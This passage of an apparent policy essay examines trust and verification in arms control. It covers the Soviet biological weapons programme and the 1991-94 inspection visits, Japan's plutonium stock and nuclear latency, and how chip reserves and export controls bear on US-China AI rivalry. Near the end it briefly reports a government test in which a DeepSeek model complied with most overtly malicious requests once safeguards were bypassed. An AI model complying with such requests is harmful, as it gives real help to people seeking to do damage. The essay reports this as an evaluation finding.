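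In 1979 an accident at a military institute in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores over parts of the city and six villages outside it. At least 68 people died, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The release made Western governments suspicious, but they did not mount a concerted response. By the mid-1980s British and American intelligence had gathered a good deal of worrying material, though much of the earlier evidence was thin or of doubtful value.

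In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and gave the account of the programme that convinced top officials. This was fourteen years after the Convention took effect, and detection had taken far longer than breakout. Yet the United States did not race. Nobody has shown that it restarted a weapons programme after Sverdlovsk or after Pasechnik's revelations, probably more because it needed little trust in Soviet compliance to keep complying itself than because it believed Soviet promises.

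American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes papers in which Soviet leaders debated how to keep the programme secret despite the protests. At the same time, Gorbachev was making large concessions on nuclear and conventional arms. The military also lied to him and the Politburo about the programme. A rival's behaviour in one negotiation may be a poor guide to its behaviour in another, because different people can control the weapons involved.

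In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted under American pressure that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until March 1992. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but left them in their posts.

### Did Soviet officials think the Americans were cheating?

This history appears to fit the deterrence model, since one side disarmed and the other used the opportunity to get ahead. Zilinskas repeats a report that Leonid Brezhnev told the Politburo in 1971 that détente was temporary. According to the report, he said the Soviet Union would take Western credits and technology, continue its military programmes, and return to a more aggressive foreign policy by the mid-1980s. If Brezhnev said this, he was describing an expansionist state, but he was also trying to win over colleagues who opposed détente and may have exaggerated.

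Other evidence suggests that fear was a motive. In August 1967 a secret Soviet decree reviewed what its drafters saw as a large and successful American chemical and biological programme, and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, found a reference to the decree in an archive index but never obtained the text. The American programme was real in 1967, but after Nixon closed it, the KGB (the Soviet security service) told scientists in secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists dismissed the briefings as a crude appeal to patriotism, but others, especially in the military, may have believed them.

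In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team through former weapons laboratories in the United States that were becoming a cancer research centre. The visit did little to change Soviet minds. The conversion had hardly begun, the building looked much as the Army had left it, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. A suspicious official could easily conclude that the Americans had moved the work elsewhere, and Smirnov probably argued that it had gone to private companies and universities.

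American agencies had encouraged this suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they also used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Garthoff's *Polyakov's Run* (2000) identifies Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans, as one of the channels. Garthoff observed that the Soviet leadership stepped up its biological work in January 1973, around the time it received the disinformation.

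Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote the standard history of the programme, drawing on interviews with about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists and many other sources. They called the deception "a horrendous mistake". The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises their view that it may have strengthened a belief that Soviet officials already held. They thought it might also have led to the large expansion of work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the Convention. Both positions can be right, since a false report can persuade planners to make more of one weapon without being the reason they have a weapons programme.

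Leitenberg based his conclusion on interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior scientists. The Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they reveal little about decisions made fifteen years earlier. The timing does not rule out an influence either, because the false messages stopped about six months before the Central Committee approved the expansion.

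Still, the disinformation was probably not necessary for the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union began it when no other country had one and neither Germany nor the United States was its enemy. Soviet intelligence never located an American offensive facility in the two decades after 1971. A government that had armed because of a false report might have grown less worried as the years passed without confirmation. A strict worst-case planner would not, because it could not rule out a programme hidden in universities and drug companies. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans had stopped, but that people lower down did not. If so, many who carried out the programme really feared an American one, and their fear was useful to those who ran it.

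Scientists also had their own reasons. Ovchinnikov wanted money for modern biology and knew that weapons work would attract it. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas says the remark may be apocryphal, although nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the programme's most influential advocate. The American threat helped him make his case whether or not he believed in it. The Air Force officers who gave the highest missile forecasts in 1960 had been in a similar position, but no rival service in the Soviet Union could publish a lower estimate.

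Zilinskas lists several other causes. The old programme gave its advocates an institution to build on. The General Staff was keen to copy any new Western technology and believed that the United States was ahead in strategic weapons. Soviet planners also expected to keep the programme secret. A weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter, but secrecy suited a plan to surprise an enemy in wartime. Former scientists guessed that the weapons were meant for use against Americans who had survived a nuclear exchange, or against China, whose enormous population worried the General Staff after the border fighting of 1969.

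Neither of Jervis's two models accounts for all this. A leadership that feared American superiority, expected war with China and hoped to gain the upper hand over the West looks more like the state that Glaser thought the models had left out, one that is both greedy and insecure. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not determine why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them against, and Russia keeps the relevant archives closed. Carus (2014), reviewing their history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, calls the affair possibly the most serious arms control failure of the Cold War and notes how little anyone knows about the weapons and the plans for using them.

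### The visits of 1991 to 1994

After Pasechnik's defection, Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit Biopreparat sites. The British microbiologist David Kelly took part in every visit and described them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly 2002). In January 1991 the experts visited four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. Long negotiations over the terms had given the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

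At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials used quarantine rules as a pretext to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff admitted researching smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. The Soviet side also demanded return visits. In December 1991 its team toured four American sites, three of which had been part of the pre-1969 programme, and claimed that the United States had mothballed its weapons capability.

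The table gives four cases from Kelly's account in which hosts and visitors saw the same objects and disagreed about them.

| Site | What was there | The hosts' explanation | The visitors' suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leningrad, 1991 | Chambers for testing explosions and airborne particles | Agricultural projects | Weapons tests |
| Leningrad, 1991 | Sealed milling machines | Grinding salt | Grinding germs into powder |
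| Pine Bluff, Arkansas, 1991 | Old bunkers and lines for filling weapons | Remains of the programme that ended in 1969 | A capability kept in reserve |
| Evans Medical, Liverpool, 1994 | A plant that had packaged anthrax vaccine | Protection for British troops in the Gulf War | Anthrax production |

The Western suspicions were correct and the Soviet ones were not, but the equipment alone could not prove this. The visitors in Leningrad knew how to interpret the milling machines because Pasechnik had worked there. A second defector, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who had taken part in the visits on the Soviet side, later confirmed that the Soviets had deceived the visitors.

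In a joint statement in September 1992, the United States, Britain and Russia tried to formalise the visits. Russia agreed to let the other two countries visit any non-military biological site at any time, provided that they respected commercial secrets. It also promised information about the old programme. The three countries planned working groups on defence, on converting weapons plants and on exchanging scientists, but arguments over access to military sites soon displaced nearly all of this.

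The next Western visits, in October 1993 and January 1994, went to four Russian sites. Two of them shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the visitors. The Russians treated each organisation as a separate site, so inspecting a neighbouring building would have used up one of the four visits. Even so, the teams found hardened production buildings, test chambers and space for weapons-filling lines at three of the sites, all evidence of work since 1975. They also found much stricter containment than the current work required. Kelly thought the visits bore out what Pasechnik had said about the sites but did not produce a "smoking gun".

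Russian teams then visited three sites in the United States and one in Britain. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in. One of the plants, at Vigo in Indiana, contained equipment for growing anthrax and filling weapons. It dated from the Second World War, and the owners had left it standing because demolition was expensive. A state can evidently comply with the convention and still have an abandoned weapons plant or a company that refuses to admit inspectors.

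### Why looking did not help

Both facts affect how inspection changes trust. Suppose A starts with a trust of 0.70, as in the worked example, and its inspectors find a chamber for testing airborne germs in one of B's laboratories. If 90 per cent of honest laboratories of this kind have such a chamber and every weapons laboratory does, A's trust falls only to 0.68. Suppose instead that B's officials refuse to open a room. If honest hosts refuse half the time, to protect commercial or defence secrets, and cheats refuse 90 per cent of the time, A's trust falls from 0.70 to 0.56. That is below the threshold of 2/3, so A abandons the agreement, even though B may only have been protecting a drug formula.

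The figures are illustrative, but the actual visits showed a similar asymmetry. The visitors learned little from the equipment, which defenders and attackers both use, and more from the obstruction, which made them more suspicious. Kelly concluded that letting a host hide part of a site works only if the host cooperates a great deal, and that a host who abuses the arrangement creates new suspicion. After three rounds of visits, Western analysts still disagreed about whether the Russian programme was running, dormant or beyond revival.

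Offensive and defensive work on biological weapons is hard to tell apart, so it does not meet Jervis's condition of distinguishability. The overlap extends to research as well as equipment. Soviet offensive and defensive work often took place in the same institutes, and one official aim of the defensive programme was to estimate the damage an enemy's weapons might do, which requires studying how those weapons would work. A rival that learns of such research cannot tell whether it is meant for attack or defence, so it can neither confirm its worst case nor rule it out. It needs evidence of purpose, which in the Soviet case came mainly from defectors. Sceptics of AI arms control see the same difficulty in AI, which is even more entangled with civilian life.

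A full and confidential account of past work by each government might have supplied some of that evidence. The Americans and the British gave such an account in 1994. The Russians did not reciprocate at the time, and their presentation later that year fell well short of what the other two expected. The talks gradually stopped after 1995. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state about the process but received no answer.

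The visits also damaged the effort to create an inspectorate for the Convention. Pfizer's reaction spread through the American drug industry, and Kelly names it as one reason the United States rejected a draft verification protocol in July 2001, after more than six years of negotiation. That September the *New York Times* reported that secret American research on defence against germ weapons was pushing the limits of the treaty. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that, according to diplomats, the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations to the other parties. The purpose may well have been defensive, but other governments could check this no better than the Americans had been able to check Biopreparat.

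Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and officially maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research, which the Convention allows. Foreign inspectors have never entered Russia's three main military biological institutes, so they cannot disprove the claim for those sites or find out what the institutes do now.

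## Japan's plutonium and other nuclear hedges

Japan's plutonium stock is the closest historical parallel to a compute reserve that an AI agreement allows. The stock is public and lawful, unlike the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was secret and broke a treaty, but Japan could turn it into nuclear weapons. Japan has held tonnes of plutonium for decades, near China, Russia and North Korea, which all have nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which Japan promised not to build a bomb, is still in force.

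Plutonium forms in nuclear reactors as uranium fuel burns. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium, which can then fuel other reactors or form the core of a bomb. Japan once hoped to run a fleet of fast reactors on plutonium, and its electricity companies paid British and French plants to reprocess their spent fuel. Japan never built the fleet. The prototype, Monju, is being decommissioned, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan*. Japan now plans to burn the plutonium in ordinary reactors, mixed with uranium in a fuel called MOX.

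### What Japan holds

Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to Japan's Cabinet Office in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays civilian, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The last column of the table divides the Japanese figures by 8 kilograms.

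| Location | Plutonium | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing facilities in Japan | 3.8 tonnes | 470 |
| Fuel fabrication plant in Japan | 3.9 tonnes | 490 |
| Reactors and research sites in Japan | 2.2 tonnes | 280 |
| Britain | 21.7 tonnes | 2,700 |
| France | 12.8 tonnes | 1,600 |
| Total | 44.4 tonnes | 5,550 |

Japan would find the stock harder to use for weapons than its size suggests. Nearly four-fifths of it is in Britain and France, which would have to release it. Most of the rest is MOX powder or finished fuel, so bomb-makers would have to separate the plutonium again and turn it into metal. Only about two-thirds of the plutonium in Japan consists of isotopes that fission easily, well below the share weapons designers prefer, though American officials have long held that a competent designer could use such material.

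Even so, the time to a bomb could be short. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts quoted in Matthew Fuhrmann's chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, warned that countries with separated plutonium could make weapons from it "within weeks". Fuhrmann, a political scientist, considers the common remark that Japan is a screwdriver's turn from a bomb an exaggeration. Inspectors have traditionally aimed to detect the diversion of such material within about a month. If the panel is right, a Japanese breakout might take no longer than its discovery. In the worked example, the other side could no longer catch up at that point.

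Japan has done a good deal to reassure other countries about its plutonium stock. It has published annual figures since 1994, and since 2018 its policy has been to reduce the total. It also promises to hold no plutonium without a specific purpose. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that its inspectors had found no sign of diversion or undeclared activities, and concluded that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful use.

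Japan's plutonium accounts are detailed enough to show small discrepancies. In 2025 the measured stock at the reprocessing facilities was 3.2 kilograms less than the books recorded, or two-fifths of a significant quantity. Measurement errors or plutonium stuck to equipment can explain such a gap, which is tiny relative to the 3.8 tonnes on the books. But the facilities recovered no plutonium that year. At a plant separating 7 tonnes a year, a 1 per cent measurement error would produce a discrepancy of 70 kilograms, nearly nine significant quantities, and inspectors would have to rely on cameras and seals to rule out theft.

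That difficulty may soon be practical. The government wants to complete a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho by March 2027, the end of fiscal 2026, and a MOX fuel plant beside it the following year, according to Jiji Press's *Japan White Paper Highlights Importance of Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026). The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) does not expect Rokkasho to recover any plutonium in fiscal 2026, and projects that one power station will use about 0.7 tonnes. At that rate, the existing stock would last more than sixty years. Anyone who doubts the official purpose will start from that figure. The published data have also become harder to follow. Matsukubo complains in *Reference Material*, a note for a Japanese citizens' group, that the government has merged the holdings of separate operators since around the end of 2022.

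### How the neighbours responded

Chinese diplomats have complained for years that Japan holds far more plutonium than its reactors can use. Remarks by Japanese officials give them some further grounds for suspicion. Two former defence ministers have described the country's nuclear capacity as a kind of deterrent. An unnamed defence official said that if a North Korean missile hit Japanese soil, even one without a nuclear warhead, Japan would probably start building weapons. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024) cites these remarks as evidence that governments try to gain leverage from bombs they have not built. China is less open about its own holdings. Japan's Cabinet Office lists China's civilian plutonium at the end of 2024 as "Unreported", while it gives figures of 140.9 tonnes for Britain, 113.7 for France and 66.1 for Russia.

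China had nuclear weapons before Japan had a plutonium stock, so the stock can't have caused China to build them. North Korea built its weapons more out of fear of the United States. If Japan broke out, each of its three nuclear-armed neighbours could still retaliate. In terms of the payoff table, they would lose relatively little from a betrayal, so they can tolerate the stock while complaining about it. Two parties to an AI agreement would lose more, because neither would already have the capability that the other might break out to get.

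The American alliance probably matters as much as the inspections. Japan would risk losing American protection if it built a bomb, and Fuhrmann credits American alliances with much of the restraint shown by West Germany, Japan and South Korea. But the arrangement also gives allies bargaining power. Fuhrmann finds that the United States tends to station more troops on their territory as their nuclear capabilities mature, apparently because it worries that they might arm. If the alliance weakened, China would have more reason to fear the same 9.9 tonnes of plutonium.

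South Korea is the neighbour most likely to want what Japan has. In the 1970s it tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, recommended telling Seoul that the whole range of its security and political relations with the United States was at stake. South Korea also had a weapons programme in that period, but Japan's plutonium doesn't seem to have been the cause. The programme followed a series of North Korean provocations, including an attempt on the president's life.

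A 1988 agreement gave Japan advance American consent to reprocess spent fuel, while South Korea still needs Washington's permission, and South Korean politicians have long called the difference unfair. Their stated reasons for wanting to enrich and reprocess are civilian ones, namely a secure fuel supply and a way to deal with the spent fuel filling the storage pools. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States said that it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses. This is a demand for equal treatment with Japan, which a South Korean government could make even if it did not fear a Japanese bomb. If an AI agreement let one party keep a larger reserve than others, the others could make similar demands.

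Saudi Arabia is a clearer example of a country hedging in response to another country's hedge. The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep its enrichment technology, and Saudi Arabia then showed interest in having the same, as Whitlark and Mehta noted in *Hedging Our Bets* (2019). Other governments want enrichment for commercial reasons. According to *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, the spread of small reactors is leading more countries to ask for enrichment to be sure of their fuel supply.

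### Latency and hedging

Political scientists use the term nuclear latency for the capacity to build nuclear weapons in a state that has not built them. Whitlark and Mehta measure it by whether the state has a working plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, because obtaining this fissile material is by far the hardest step towards a bomb. Fuhrmann distinguishes partial latency, meaning gram quantities of the material in a laboratory, from full latency, meaning plants that can produce enough for at least one weapon.

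Hedging explains why a state keeps a latent ability to build nuclear weapons. In a 2002 article, Ariel Levite defined it as a strategy of keeping, or seeming to keep, a realistic option to acquire weapons fairly quickly. Vipin Narang later divided hedgers into three types. Technical hedgers have the means to build weapons but no deliberate plan to use them. Insurance hedgers shorten the time they would need to build a bomb in case a threat grows or an ally abandons them. Hard hedgers stop just short of building a weapon, usually because their leaders disagree. Japan fits the insurance type best. Its leaders have good reason to be vague about this, since a hedge alarms fewer people if it looks like ordinary energy policy.

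One country can worry its neighbours much more than another with the same latency. In the early 1980s Belgium could probably have built a bomb as quickly as Argentina, and perhaps sooner. Argentina was running a programme to produce bomb material, which worried other governments. Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974, and Fuhrmann found no indication that anyone feared a Belgian bomb. In the 1950s, when Belgium was planning that plant, the CIA had expected strong pressure for a Belgian weapon if France and West Germany acquired nuclear weapons.

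Open programmes also seem to be better received. Whitlark and Mehta, working with Eleonora Mattiacci, found that the United States made more cooperative gestures towards latent states with open programmes, such as Japan after 1972. Their later article, *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022), traces the problem to uncertainty about a latent state's intentions. The finding covers only American behaviour, and Washington may have been trying to buy off potential proliferators, so it is weak evidence of how a frightened rival would react.

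### Does latency deter or provoke?

According to Fuhrmann, a latent nuclear state might deter an attack in three ways. It can threaten to build a bomb if attacked, threaten to build one and then use it, or leave the attacker unsure whether it already has one. The threat to build works only with an unspoken promise not to build if others leave the state alone, because a rival who expects the bomb anyway gains nothing by holding back. Similarly, a compute reserve would discourage cheating only if the other party believed that the owner would leave the reserve unused as long as both complied.

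Pessimists expect latency to cause the instability it is meant to prevent. Kenneth Waltz thought that if one state without nuclear weapons began building them, others would hurry to do the same, for fear of the advantage the first would gain. The strategist Herman Kahn called such a contest a "mobilization war", and a race between compute reserves would be much the same.

The first statistical studies of whether nuclear latency deters other states reached opposite conclusions. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) identified 31 countries that were latent at some point between 1939 and 2012, 10 of which went on to acquire weapons. They found preliminary evidence that latent states were less likely to be targets of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Two years later, Mehta and Whitlark examined a range of military and bargaining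 outcomes and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Latent states were no safer from military disputes than others, and the United States was more likely to impose sanctions on them.

The two studies do roughly agree in suggesting that latent states are more likely to start military disputes themselves, which is a problem for anybody proposing a reserve. If that is right, a neighbour has some reason to grow more wary when a state acquires the means to build a bomb, even if that state intends it as a precaution.

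Fuhrmann's book offers a way to reconcile the findings. He and his collaborators identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. He then divided the programmes by whether the state was racing for a bomb, as in the Manhattan Project and Iraq's programme of the 1980s. He calls those programmes unrestrained and the others restrained, though a state with a restrained programme may still be keeping the option of a bomb open.

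One of his tests uses votes at the United Nations to measure how similar the foreign policies of pairs of rival states were between 1946 and 2010. He matched pairs in which one state acquired a plant with similar pairs, then compared how much each group's voting changed. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the groups but assumes that both would have followed the same trend without the new plant. The rivals' positions grew 8 to 12 per cent closer, for at least six years, after a restrained state acquired a plant, and moved 10 to 32 per cent further apart after an unrestrained state did.

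He also found that latent states that showed restraint faced fewer international crises, and that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Without restraint, latency deterred less reliably and led to arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 is an example of such an attack. The American and Israeli bombing of Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025 is arguably another, although Iran's intentions were in dispute.

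The finding about rivals' weapons is more useful here than the one about voting, because a rival that chooses not to arm has at least not entered a spiral. A state may vote more like its rival out of either trust or new fear. Henry Kissinger predicted that Iran's latency would make other countries reorient themselves towards Tehran, but not because they felt reassured.

In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) argued that a state seeking concessions from Washington does best with a moderate amount of nuclear latency. If it has too little, its threat to build a bomb isn't credible, and if it has too much, others assume it will build one whatever they offer.

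### Why the numbers settle less than they seem to

Whitlark and Mehta found that alliances, long-standing rivalries and economic capacity drive states to seek nuclear latency, and that energy needs generally do not. Of the 32 latent states they studied, 10 had built nuclear weapons, 17 others had run a weapons programme at some time, and only 5 had never had one. A suspicious observer could fairly conclude that most states that have had latency have at some point wanted a bomb. States that acquire latency because they are in danger will also have more disputes afterwards, whether or not latency caused them.

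Selection bias can also make seeking latency look safer than it is. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, before either country had a plant for producing bomb material on any scale. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking another state's nuclear facilities. If the most alarming programmes tend to end before their owners become latent, data on latent states will understate the danger of trying to become one.

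The division into restrained and unrestrained programmes raises a harder problem because it depends on judging intentions. Fuhrmann coded what each state was actually doing, but deterrence and provocation depend on what its rivals believed. He acknowledges that governments disagree about the same programme, as do officials within one government. He regards his case studies as the main evidence and the statistics as secondary. The coding may also hide reverse causation. A state whose relations with its rival are improving has less reason to race for a bomb, so better relations could be causing the restraint rather than resulting from it.

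There are also very few cases. Lodgaard, a Norwegian scholar who reviewed the book, gives the totals as 13 countries that reached partial latency, 10 that reached full latency and 10 that built weapons. A dataset of rival pairs over six decades has many rows, but they all derive from the decisions of these 33 governments. Dividing the countries by restraint leaves a handful in each group, and relabelling one or two could plausibly change the result. The three datasets also differ on how many latent states there have been.

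If the effect depends on restraint, a state needs a way to show it. Fuhrmann suggests joining the NPT and complying with it, and avoiding work that has no civilian use, such as preparing a test site. But in another statistical analysis, none of three kinds of costly signal changed a latent state's chance of becoming a target. Reassurance may also make no difference to a rival that is arming against another state. South Korea could hardly have prevented North Korea's first test in 2006 by promising to stay non-nuclear, because North Korea was arming against the United States.

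Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, thought Germany, the Netherlands and Japan were best placed to benefit from latent deterrence, because all three can make fissile material and few observers believe they are racing to build a bomb. He suggested that American allies could use the threat of building one to deter adversaries such as China. Any government that did this openly would make its restraint harder to believe.

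### How chips differ from plutonium

Several proposals for governing AI treat advanced chips as the counterpart of plutonium, a scarce physical input that governments can count and control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, through this comparison or others. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is hard for outsiders to detect, and that private companies do much of the work. Hatz replies that the analogy's failures can be useful because they show which nuclear methods will not transfer. Chips held in reserve differ from plutonium in three ways that change the incentive to hoard them.

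Plutonium can be stored for years with little loss. The Japanese plutonium in Britain shrank by 20 kilograms in 2025, less than a tenth of one per cent, presumably through radioactive decay. Chips, by contrast, lose value within years as better ones appear. If performance doubles every two years, a reserve of 100,000 chips would match only 25,000 of the chips that a rival could buy four years later. Yet until they broke down, the old chips could still complete a banned run of a fixed size as quickly as when they were new. The reserve therefore loses its value as insurance against a better-equipped cheat faster than it loses its usefulness for breaking the agreement. A government that wants to stay insured has to keep buying chips, and unless it destroys or sells the old ones, its rivals will see its reserve grow every year.

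Better training methods, by contrast, make old chips more dangerous. The IAEA has used its figure of 8 kilograms for decades because the amount of plutonium needed for a first bomb changes little. The computing needed to reach a forbidden capability, however, can fall quickly. In the worked example, one advance in training methods cut the breakout time of an unchanged reserve by two-thirds. The advance would also shorten the victim's own run, but detection would not speed up to match, so the cheat would gain more. A limit on chips would have to fall with each advance to give the same protection.

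The third difference is financial. Plutonium is expensive to guard and is used up when a reactor burns it, whereas a chip can serve paying customers today and still be available for a banned run tomorrow. Keeping chips idle would forgo the income they could earn, so a government would probably prefer to hedge with busy commercial data centres, which would also attract less attention than a locked warehouse. Japan's rule against holding plutonium without a purpose lets critics compare its 44 tonnes with the 0.7 tonnes it plans to use. The same comparison would not reveal a surplus of chips, since nearly every chip has a customer.

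This makes commercial chips weaker evidence of bad intentions than a plutonium stock, because security seekers and expansionists would both own them in large numbers. It also makes them a hedge that costs almost nothing to keep. Anyone tracking chips would have to establish what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Storing chips abroad would also be less reassuring than storing plutonium abroad. Japan cannot use its plutonium in Britain and France until someone ships it home, but a government could run a banned computation over a network on chips in another country, unless the host cut the connection.

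## Chips and frontier models: the rivalry between the United States and China

Since 2022 the United States has tried to limit how many advanced AI chips China can obtain. The two countries have no agreement limiting AI development, so neither has a treaty to hedge against yet. But each already has to guess what the other wants its chips for, and the mistrust this creates would carry over into any agreement. If a spiral is already under way, the parties might start out below the trust threshold.

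### Controls and responses

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo, who opposes the policy, traces it to two ideas. One was compute governance, the view that governments can steer AI by controlling the hardware it needs. The other was that the United States should exploit "choke points", technologies China cannot easily replace. People who favoured compute governance at first worried about anyone misusing AI, but by 2022 their main concern was China.

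The US government later extended the controls to more chips and tools, and restricted sales to companies across China's chip industry. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, made a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules. It was used mainly for inference, which means running a finished model. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned exports of that chip too. By May, China had retaliated by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which carmakers and other manufacturers need.

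Chinese AI companies also found ways round the controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, describes several of them. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth 2.5 billion dollars to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. The controls do not prevent this, because American law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close the gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. Chinese labs have also opened thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI companies and trained their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation.

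This looks like a spiral, in which each restriction leads to a workaround and each workaround to calls for tighter restrictions. But some of the Chinese effort is not a response to the controls, since Beijing launched its main programmes for making chips at home years before the controls began. Those programmes have made slow progress. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027.

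The United States has also loosened its export controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia ship its highly capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

American language has been more consistent. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. A month later *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) noted that this view was gaining influence, though policy still aimed at a general technological lead over China. By September 2026 President Trump was proclaiming, "WHOEVER WINS AI,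 WINS!"

Later that month, after a summit between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The American side called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese side the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The channel could help with misreadings like those in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, where two peaceful states can stay trapped in conflict because one does not know what the other thinks it saw. But neither side gives anything up by taking part, so the channel reveals little about their intentions.

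### Security and profit

The United States justifies the controls on security grounds, so its case depends partly on whether Chinese AI is civilian. Triolo wrote in 2025 that all the companies developing China's most advanced models were civilian, with few or no links to the armed forces. A year later Anthropic reported that the Chinese military was buying commercial AI systems and using DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both claims may be true, since an army can use a civilian company's model. An American planner therefore learns little about the danger from knowing that a company is civilian.

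Commercial interests favor both looser and tighter American controls. Chip and equipment makers lose sales to the controls, and Triolo puts the cost to the industry at hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies that sell AI models gain if their Chinese competitors are short of chips. Anthropic recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation and government support for exports of American AI, all of which would help its own business. This does not make the argument wrong, but Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it to past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. The Air Force's missile forecasts of 1960 are a possible example.

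The American decisions to ban sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and to allow sales of the H200 are hard to explain by a single motive. Nvidia had designed the H20 to be legal to export, so a government that cared only about trade would not have banned it. But the government would probably not have allowed H200 sales if it were convinced that a few months' lead in AI would decide the world's future. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that American policy might change again within a year, and that they need their own chips whatever the motive.

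Commercial motives also make the evidence about China harder to interpret. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used the announcement to argue against a pause in American development. But Alibaba sells computing services, and such a roadmap could attract customers and investors even if the Chinese state had no plan to reach superintelligence first.

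### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Anthropic argues for widening the American lead over China in AI. It expects transformative AI by 2028 and thinks that American models are now at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It says the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acted at once on chips and distillation. Anthropic wants this lead mainly because it fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use advanced AI to repress its own citizens and to hack or fight other countries.

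Anthropic also argues that if Chinese labs are close behind, American and Chinese companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In one American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they will go best when the United States is far ahead.

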